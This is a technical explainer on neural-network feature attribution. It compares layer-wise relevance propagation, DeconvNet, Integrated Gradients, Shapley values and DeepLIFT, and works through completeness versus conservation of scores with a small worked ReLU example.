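# Completeness in relevance propagation and deconvolution: why attribution scores need not add up to a model's output, and what sets their size instead

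## Attribution scores and what it means for them to add up

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its part in the output. For an image classifier, for example, the input is a photograph and the features are its pixels. The number is called the feature's attribution, or score. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. Users mostly view the scores as a heatmap in the shape of the input.

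Some methods require the scores to sum to the output, or to the change in output from some reference input. A score then has the same unit as the output, and a pixel with a score of 0.3 contributes 0.3 to that total. Other methods set no total, so the size of a score has to be interpreted differently. Published accounts disagree about which group layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the older methods for neural networks, belongs to. They often mention it together with the deconvolutional network method (DeconvNet), which works quite differently.

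### Forward and backward through a small network

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Unit j multiplies the activation aᵢ of each unit i in the layer below by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products, and adds a constant bⱼ, its bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ

In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, the unit's activation is aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ), so positive values pass unchanged and negative values become zero. The activations of the lowest layer are the input features. Training sets the weights and biases, and an attribution method takes them as given. The output to be explained is one number, f(x). For a classifier, this is either the score of one class or its probability, which a final softmax function computes from the scores of all the classes.

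The forward pass computes f(x) from the input upward. A backward pass runs from the output down to the inputs and reuses the values of the forward pass. To make this possible, frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow record the forward pass as a graph, which *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes. Its nodes are the operations, and its edges lead from each operation to the ones that supplied its inputs. The graph is usually used to compute the gradient. The backward pass then starts with a value of 1 at the output and multiplies by the weights on the way down. At each ReLU, the signal continues only if the unit was active in the forward pass. The result at feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with that feature. LRP and DeconvNet also work from the output down to the inputs, but they use different rules. LRP starts from f(x) and divides it among the units below,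 while DeconvNet clips negative signals on the way down.

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to try all this by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
f = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃

The only bias is the −1 in h₁. The input to explain is (2, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0).

| | at (2, 1) | at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
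| h₂ | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| h₃ | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| f | 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 | 0 |

So the output rises from 0 to 3. At (2, 1) the units h₁ and h₂ are active and h₃ is not, and the backward pass gives ∂f/∂x₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 2 + 1 = 3. Gradient times input is a simple method that multiplies each feature's value by its derivative, which gives scores of 2 · 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 · 3 = 3 for x₂. They sum to 5, although the output is 3. Near (2, 1) the network computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, and gradient times input leaves out the −2, which is the bias of h₁ multiplied by its output weight.

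### Two totals: completeness and conservation

The commonest requirement on the total uses a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of the features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines it as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model assigns a score near zero. Completeness is the requirement that the scores φᵢ account for the whole change from the baseline:

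Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan stated completeness as an axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The paper introduced Integrated Gradients, which satisfies the axiom by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, lists other names for the property, including "summation to delta" and, from cooperative game theory, "efficiency". The latter comes from the problem of sharing a cost among several agents, whose individual charges must add up to the total.

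Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. In the example network, the scores (1, 2) and (5, −2) are both complete, since each pair sums to 3. The required sum depends on the baseline as well as the input. With (0, 1) as the baseline, where f = 1, complete scores for the same input must sum to 2. Changing the baseline can also change the division without changing the sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives the two features ½ each from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Both answers are valid, because the second baseline already has x₁ = 1, so only the change in x₂ remains to be explained.

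Conservation is a requirement of another sort. It comes from LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced as a pixel-by-pixel decomposition of a classifier's decision. The quantity that LRP passes down is called relevance. All of it starts at the output, where the relevance equals f(x), and each layer has to hand on as much as it received. *What is relevant in a text document?* gives the consequence: the relevances in every layer, down to the inputs, sum to the prediction score. At the input layer this reads

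Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x)

The formula contains no baseline, so *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes LRP as a method with an implicit baseline. It describes relevance as neither created nor destroyed between layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) qualifies this, stating that relevance is conserved except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb. A stabilizer is a small constant in the denominator of a propagation rule that prevents the division from producing extremely large values when the denominator is near zero. Relevance that a rule assigns to a bias or a stabilizer never reaches an input feature.

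If A is the absorbed relevance, the input scores of LRP sum to f(x) − A. They conserve the output when A = 0 and are complete when A = f(x′). Both conditions hold only when A = f(x′) = 0.

A linear model shows the difference between completeness and conservation of the output. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from such a model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, takes wᵢxᵢ as the contribution of feature i, and then presents LRP as a generalization whose scores sum to f(x). But the contributions in the linear model sum to f(x) − b. For example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4 has an output of 9 at (1, 1). The contributions are 2 and 3, and their sum of 5 equals the change from the baseline (0, 0), where f = 4. These scores are complete but do not conserve the output. If the bias of 4 is spread over the two features, the scores sum to 9 and are no longer complete for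 that baseline. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the handling of biases as a main difference between LRP variants. It reports that some variants distribute the bias evenly over the inputs at normalization layers, some exclude it from the redistribution, and some omit it altogether.

In the linear model, the bias absorbs an amount equal to f(0), so completeness still holds. This equality breaks down with hidden layers because the amount a bias absorbs depends on the input being explained, while f(x′) is fixed. In the example network, the bias contributes −2 to the output at (2, 1) and nothing at (0, 0), where h₁ is off.

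*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that completeness without a baseline, which requires the scores to sum to f(x), conflicts with the null-feature axiom. Most authors accept this axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. If a model returns 4 for every input, every feature must score zero, so the scores cannot sum to 4. Completeness with a baseline x′ avoids the conflict because it requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is also 0 for this model. A method that conserves f(x) must either assign relevance to features that do nothing or assign the 4 to the bias.

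People often treat the two totals as the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives part of the reason, which is that most deep networks allow a baseline whose output is near zero. The paper considers a model with outputs between 0 and 1, and the assumption is reasonable for a probability because a black image should not look much like any particular class among a thousand. The assumption is weaker for class scores before the softmax, where zero has no special meaning because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite-image classifiers, nevertheless states that the scores from both LRP and Integrated Gradients sum to f(x). For Integrated Gradients, this is correct only when the baseline output is zero.

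### Two statements that do not agree

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a game-theoretic account of attribution that leaves out methods such as LRP and deconvolutional networks, which "do not attempt to satisfy completeness", so some other principle governs the size of their scores. The paper mentions that such methods might be adjusted to fit, but does not analyse the adjusted versions. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) take the opposite view of LRP: "It satisfies conservation by construction, hence completeness." Their comparison of backpropagation methods lists LRP as complete, but not DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, a close relative of DeconvNet that computes the gradient and clips negative signals at every ReLU.

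The bibliography of the 2023 paper partly resolves the conflict. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the DeconvNet paper, for "Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation". For "Deconvolutional networks" they cite *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg and colleagues, which introduced guided backpropagation. They also cite an actual LRP paper, by Binder and colleagues, but elsewhere. If the references are right and the names are off by one place, the sentence is about DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, and it is true of both. As printed, however, it names LRP, and readers will take it as a claim about LRP.

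Even as printed, the statement is defensible, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define completeness by f(x) − f(x′), while LRP aims at f(x). The inference about magnitude is the problem, because the principle that governs the size of LRP's scores is itself a rule about their sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also have a separate reason for leaving LRP out, which is that they consider only methods that depend on the function a network computes and not on how the network computes it. This restriction is close to the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. LRP uses the individual weights and activations. In the example network, h₃ − h₂ always equals x₂ − x₁, so one could replace the two units with direct connections without changing f, but LRP's definition doesn't guarantee that the scores would stay the same.

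Sarpong and Commey are right about what LRP aims at, but they infer completeness from conservation too quickly. Their own axioms require the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′) for completeness and to f(x) for conservation. They recognize this difference for FullGrad, which adds the contributions of the biases to gradient times input, noting that its total is f(x) and not the change from the baseline. The same is true of LRP when it conserves f(x).

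### Three ways of being incomplete

The word "incomplete" covers three situations here, and the disagreement largely goes away once one keeps them apart.

DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, have no target sum, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the total their scores leave out. The scores also need not grow with the output. In the example network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 3), which sums to 4, and the output is 3. At (20, 10) the gradient is still (1, 3), but the output is 48.

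LRP is designed to produce scores that sum to the model's output, but they don't when its rules let biases or stabilizers absorb relevance. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule, a common LRP rule with a stabilizer ε, satisfies completeness for a zero baseline if the network has no additive biases and every nonlinearity maps zero to zero. Their proof assumes that ε is negligibly small. They also proved that on ReLU networks the rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. On the example network it therefore gives 2 and 3, which sum to 5, and the bias absorbs −2. "Absorbs" is slightly misleading here, because a negative share at the bias makes the input scores sum to more than the output. DeepLIFT, a backward method that propagates differences from a baseline, is also designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues show that it fails to do so when a network multiplies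 activations together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do.

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy is inconsistent about when gradient times input is complete. They note that it coincides with LRP on ReLU networks without biases, yet they list LRP as complete and gradient times input as complete only if f is linear. A ReLU network without biases is generally not linear, but doubling its input doubles its output, which is enough for gradient times input to sum to f(x). Since f(0) = 0, both methods are complete for the zero baseline on these networks.

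Finally, a method can distribute its total in full and still be incomplete, because that total is f(x) rather than f(x) − f(x′). LRP does this when its rules return the bias's share to the inputs, and so does FullGrad when its bias terms are counted. In the example network with baseline (0, 1), a conserving method distributes 3, while a complete one distributes 2. The difference is f(x′), which is the same for every input compared with that baseline. One forward pass on the baseline is enough to compute it, whereas absorbed relevance has to be measured separately for each input.

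## The case for scores that sum to the change in output

The demand for a fixed sum comes from the cost-sharing problem in cooperative game theory. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) gives the example of apps that drain a phone's battery. Two apps that need the phone's location at the same moment can share one GPS reading, so together they use less power than they would separately. Suppose one app alone would use 6 units of charge, the other alone 5, and both together 8. Assigning each app what it would use alone gives a total of 11, which is more than the battery lost. Assigning each app only what it adds to the other's use gives 3 and 2, which leaves 3 units unassigned. In a balanced allocation, the two shares sum to exactly 8.

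Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply this to machine learning. The model is the cost function, the features are the players, and the attributions are the cost shares. They regard efficiency, their name for balance, as "part of the framing of the attribution problem". Asking how the features share responsibility for a change in output already means asking for shares that add up to the whole change.

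In a cost-sharing problem, an empty group costs nothing, but a network's output on the baseline x′ is usually not zero. Subtracting f(x′) gives the network the same zero starting point, so the total to divide among the inputs is f(x) − f(x′) rather than f(x).

### The Shapley value

A game needs a value for every subset of players, but a network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. The usual solution is to let the features in a subset S keep their actual values while the others take their baseline values. The value v(S) is the output on this mixed input minus f(x′). For the example network, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), there are four subsets:

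| Features at their actual values | Mixed input | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 |

The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. If x₁ goes first, it adds 0 and x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ goes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 2. The averages are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. With n features the formula is

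φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all subsets without feature i. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In every order the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages do too.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set of players. For attributions this is completeness.
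- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- Additivity: the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves the theorem with unanimity games, which output 1 if every member of a group R is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside R receive zero by the null-player axiom, those inside R receive equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency makes each share 1/|R|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so additivity fixes the shares in all the others. The game in the table is the unanimity game for {x₂} plus twice the one for {x₁, x₂}, which gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 1 + 1 = 2, as before. Without efficiency, the other three axioms would equally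 allow shares of 5/|R|, and game theorists have studied values that drop efficiency.

*Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) points out that Shapley also assumed his value should depend only on what each coalition costs, not on how that cost arises. For neural networks, the corresponding requirement is implementation invariance.

The main practical difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, put the limit for exact computation at about 20 to 25 features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so users must use sampling or other approximations.

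### Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value switches each feature in a single jump. Robert Aumann and Shapley later developed a version for continuous quantities, in which all the features move from baseline to input together. Integrated Gradients applies this version to neural networks:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from x′ to x. To see that the scores are complete, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way. By the chain rule,

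g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The argument needs the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line, and sometimes they don't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention the function max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function has no derivative where x₁ = x₂, which holds at every point on the line.

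In the example network, the line consists of the points (2α, α), and h₁ switches on at α = 1/3. The gradient is (−1, 1) before that point and (1, 3) after it. Its average is 1/3 for x₁ and 7/3 for x₂, and multiplying by the feature changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 7/3. These scores sum to 3, as do the Shapley values of 1 and 2, so completeness alone is not a reason to prefer either set.

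Sundararajan and Najmi explain that splitting each feature's change into ever smaller steps and treating every step as a player makes the Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients. They also note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms for continuous features, so choosing one requires further axioms. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy affine scale invariance, so switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the scores unchanged. Adding demand monotonicity selects the Shapley value. This axiom requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its score. Adding proportionality instead selects Integrated Gradients. This requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values whenever the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives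 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

The choice among these methods can change an explanation considerably. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The methods disagree only on nonlinear models. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross prove that on a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all give the exact Shapley values.

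### DeepLIFT: the same total from a backward rule

DeepLIFT reaches this total in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the input and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and record the difference Δ in every unit. Their summation-to-delta rule requires the contributions of the units below to add up to the difference in the unit above:

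Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Dividing a contribution by Δxᵢ gives a multiplier, which replaces the derivative used in ordinary backpropagation. The backward pass takes the product of the multipliers along each path through the network and adds up the products. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs. The simplest version of the method, the Rescale rule, sets a ReLU's multiplier to the change in its activation divided by the change in its weighted sum.

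In the example network, the weighted sum of h₁ goes from −1 to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The multiplier is 1 for h₂ and 0 for h₃, which stays off. Tracing these back to the inputs gives multipliers of 2 · 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 for x₁ and 2 · 2/3 + 1 = 7/3 for x₂. Multiplying these by the feature changes gives scores of 2/3 and 7/3, the same as Integrated Gradients. The two methods agree because, with a single layer of ReLUs, each weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the average derivative of each ReLU equals DeepLIFT's ratio.

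With more layers, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which compute the same function. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The Rescale rule gives the same scores for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Each pair sums to 1, the change in output, so DeepLIFT is complete here even though it violates implementation invariance.

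*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the Shapley-based SHAP methods, writes DeepLIFT's total with the baseline output as a separate term, φ₀ = f(x′), so that φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x). This accounts for the full output without assigning the baseline's part to any feature.

### What the sum buys

In cost sharing, the shares must add up to the total because the bill has to be paid. A classifier's output imposes no such requirement, so the case for completeness depends on what users can do with scores that add up.

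Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness "grounds the meaning" of the scores. If all of a complete method's scores are multiplied by ten, null features still score zero, symmetric features still score equally, and the ranking stays the same. Completeness rules out this rescaling and so gives the scores a unit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers the property valuable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If an applicant's premium is 300 dollars above the baseline's, complete scores divide up those 300 dollars. The unit adds little for someone who only wants to know which pixels matter most.

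However, a score in the output's units need not equal the change in output when that input is changed. In the example network, returning x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, while raising x₁ alone from the baseline doesn't change it. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1, the average of these two effects.

A fixed total also makes scores easier to compare across inputs. The example network has the same gradient at (2, 1) and (20, 10), but its Integrated Gradients scores grow with the output, from (2/3, 7/3) to (56/3, 88/3). Such comparisons work poorly when the output has a ceiling. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a model that applies a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to x₁ + x₂. With a zero baseline, where the output is 0.5, x₁ gets a score of about 0.5 at (50, 0). At (100, 100) its score is only about 0.25, although x₁ has doubled, because the two features now share the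 same change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the value before the sigmoid. For a softmax, they also subtract the average contribution to all classes.

Users can also add scores over groups of features. They can do this with any method, but when the scores sum to the change in output, a group's sum can be expressed as a fraction of that change. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs −3%. With Integrated Gradients, a group's total is the same whether its members are treated separately or as one block, but this is not true of the Shapley value. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature receives 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ together have 2/3, but they would receive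 only ½ if treated as a single feature. The Shapley total for a region of an image can therefore depend on whether the features are pixels or patches.

Finally, the sum can be used to check the computation. Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by adding gradients at a finite number of points. In the example network, a single point at the input gives gradient times input, with a sum of 5. Ten evenly spaced points give 3.2 and a hundred give 3.02, close to the correct 3. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5% and advises users to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output. This comparison detects numerical error but not a badly chosen baseline.

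### The choice of baseline

The main objection to relying on completeness is that it holds for any baseline. In the example network, the baseline (0, 1) gives scores of 2 and 0, because x₂ does not change. The baseline (2, 0) gives 0 and 3. Both sets of scores are complete, but only x₁ matters in the first and only x₂ in the second.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how this misleads in practice. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, even if they are part of the killer whale that the network has recognized. The article also gives the hypothetical example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar level is 0, which would be fatal but gets a score of zero with an all-zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey add that the straight line from a zero baseline starts with inputs unlike the training data.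 Training does not constrain the gradients there, but they still contribute to the scores.

One reply accepts that the scores depend on the baseline and treats the choice of baseline as part of the question. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, for whom an explanation is more useful if it covers things the applicant can change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age scores zero and the other features account for the difference in output. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for networks that model physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores because maps from different baselines may be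 uncorrelated. It compared a zero baseline with each sample's mean on two physical problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness, its measure of how well the scores reflect the model, so users could not have used that measure to choose between the two baselines.

Others look for a neutral baseline, usually defined as an uninformative input for which the model's output is near zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the requirement of a near-zero output, noting that object detectors fail to meet it on a black image, and allows any baseline as long as users read the attribution scores as explaining the difference from that baseline's output. This is correct as far as completeness goes. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a proposal that defines "no information" by maximum entropy, where the model gives every class the same probability. That probability is near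 zero with a thousand classes (0.001) but 0.5 with two, so the two definitions of neutrality can conflict.

Another option is to average over many baselines, as Expected Gradients does with Integrated Gradients. It usually draws the baselines from the data, and its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output on those baselines. This avoids ignoring pixels of one particular colour, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that users must then choose a distribution instead of a single input.

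Some Shapley methods replace missing features with values from training examples that match the known ones, which can give credit to a feature the function ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to f = x₂² at the input (5, 5), in data where the two features are rarely 5 and are always 5 together. Knowing that x₁ is 5 then reveals x₂, so each feature receives half of the 22.5 difference between the output and its average. The scores are complete, but they violate the null-feature axiom because the function doesn't depend on x₁. Averaging over baselines drawn without regard to the known features avoids this, because x₁ scores zero for every baseline.

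## Layer-wise relevance propagation: a conserved total and where it is lost

The complete methods of the last section divide the change from a baseline, while LRP divides the output f(x) itself.

### The conservation principle

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. On the backward pass, each unit j sends a message Rᵢ←ⱼ to every unit i that feeds into it. The messages that a unit sends must add up to its relevance, and its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above:

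Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ
Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The relevance scores of all the units in a layer add up to f(x), and this total is the same for every layer. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this with Kirchhoff's first law, by which as much electric current leaves a junction as enters it.

The constraints allow many sets of scores. In the example network at (2, 1), h₃ is off, h₁ contributes 4 to the output and h₂ contributes −1. One could divide the output of 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions, giving 2.4 to h₁ and 0.6 to h₂. These scores add up to 3, but h₂ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. They also want the sign of a score to show whether the feature is evidence for or against the class,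 as the signed contributions 4 and −1 do.

They distribute f(x) without subtracting a baseline output because the classifiers they consider detect a class when f(x) is above zero. The state of greatest uncertainty is therefore f(x) = 0, and the scores explain the distance from it. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 first. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, usually start from the score of one class before the softmax. Zero has no special meaning for such a score, so the total loses this interpretation, although the propagation works the same way.

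### LRP-0: sharing in proportion to contributions

The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each lower unit a share of the relevance equal to its share of the weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The denominator zⱼ includes the bias, so the bias also receives a share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit with a constant activation of 1 and no inputs, so that share is not propagated further.

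The output unit of the example network has no bias, so h₁ receives 4 and h₂ receives −1, which add up to 3. The weighted sum of h₁ is 2, made up of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. The weighted sum of h₂ is 1, made up of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Multiplying each share by the unit's relevance gives the messages:

| | to x₁ | to x₂ | to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| from h₁, relevance 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
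| from h₂, relevance −1 | −2 | 1 | – |
| total | 2 | 3 | −2 |

The scores are 2 and 3, and the −2 at the bias brings their sum of 5 back to the output of 3. For a single unit, Bach and colleagues express the discrepancy as a factor:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

For h₁ the factor is 1 + 1/2, so a relevance of 4 becomes 6 in the layer below. Bach and colleagues therefore describe the bias as absorbing or injecting relevance, and suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary.

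That repair leaves open how to split the −2 between x₁ and x₂. An equal split changes the scores to 1 and 2, which happen to equal the Shapley values for the zero baseline, where x₂ alone raises the output to 1 through h₃ and x₁ alone leaves it at 0. A split in proportion to the inputs' contributions to h₁, which are 2 and 1, changes the scores to 2/3 and 7/3, the same as those of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The scores match DeepLIFT's because all the hidden units are zero at the baseline (0, 0), so each unit's activation equals its difference from the baseline and both methods divide the same quantities.

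### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The match with gradient times input on ReLU networks, already mentioned, has a short proof that works layer by layer. Write gⱼ for the derivative of the output with respect to the activation aⱼ, and suppose that every unit in some layer has the relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the rule gives

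Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼgⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

where the sum runs over the active units. An inactive unit has an activation of zero, hence no relevance, and passes nothing on. The last sum is exactly what ordinary backpropagation computes for the derivative gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ holds in the layer below too, and the argument repeats down to the inputs.

Ancona and colleagues generalize this to other nonlinearities. They show that the ε-rule, which adds a stabilizer to LRP-0, is equivalent to backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1. Tanh passes through zero, so the ratio is its average slope between zero and the input. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio's magnitude grows without bound as the input approaches zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about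 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids because a few features received most of the relevance.

On ReLU networks, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input and adds only an interpretation of them. In practice, LRP scores differ from these because users replace LRP-0 with other rules.

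### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The ε-rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the sign of the weighted sum so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

In practice ε is often small, but a large value makes it easier to see where the relevance goes. With ε = 1, the output unit divides by 4 instead of 3. It passes 3 to h₁ and −0.75 to h₂, and the stabilizer absorbs the remaining 0.75. The next step divides by 3 at h₁ and by 2 at h₂. The input scores are then 1.25 and 1.375, the bias absorbs −1, and the stabilizers of all three units absorb a total of 1.375.

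The γ-rule leaves out the stabilizer and increases the positive weights instead. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, it reads

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / [Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺] · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, this is LRP-0. As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less, and in the limit only the positive ones count.

The αβ-rule shares relevance separately among positive and negative contributions:

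Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions to unit j, with the bias included in the sum that matches its sign. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so β = 1 here is β = −1 in their paper.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

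These rules divide the same output of 3 very differently, as the example network shows. The values for the γ-rule are rounded.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of scores | Bias | Stabilizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | – |
| ε = 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 2.625 | −1 | 1.375 |
| γ = 1 | 2.17 | 1.51 | 3.69 | −0.69 | – |
| z⁺ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | – |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 | −6 | – |

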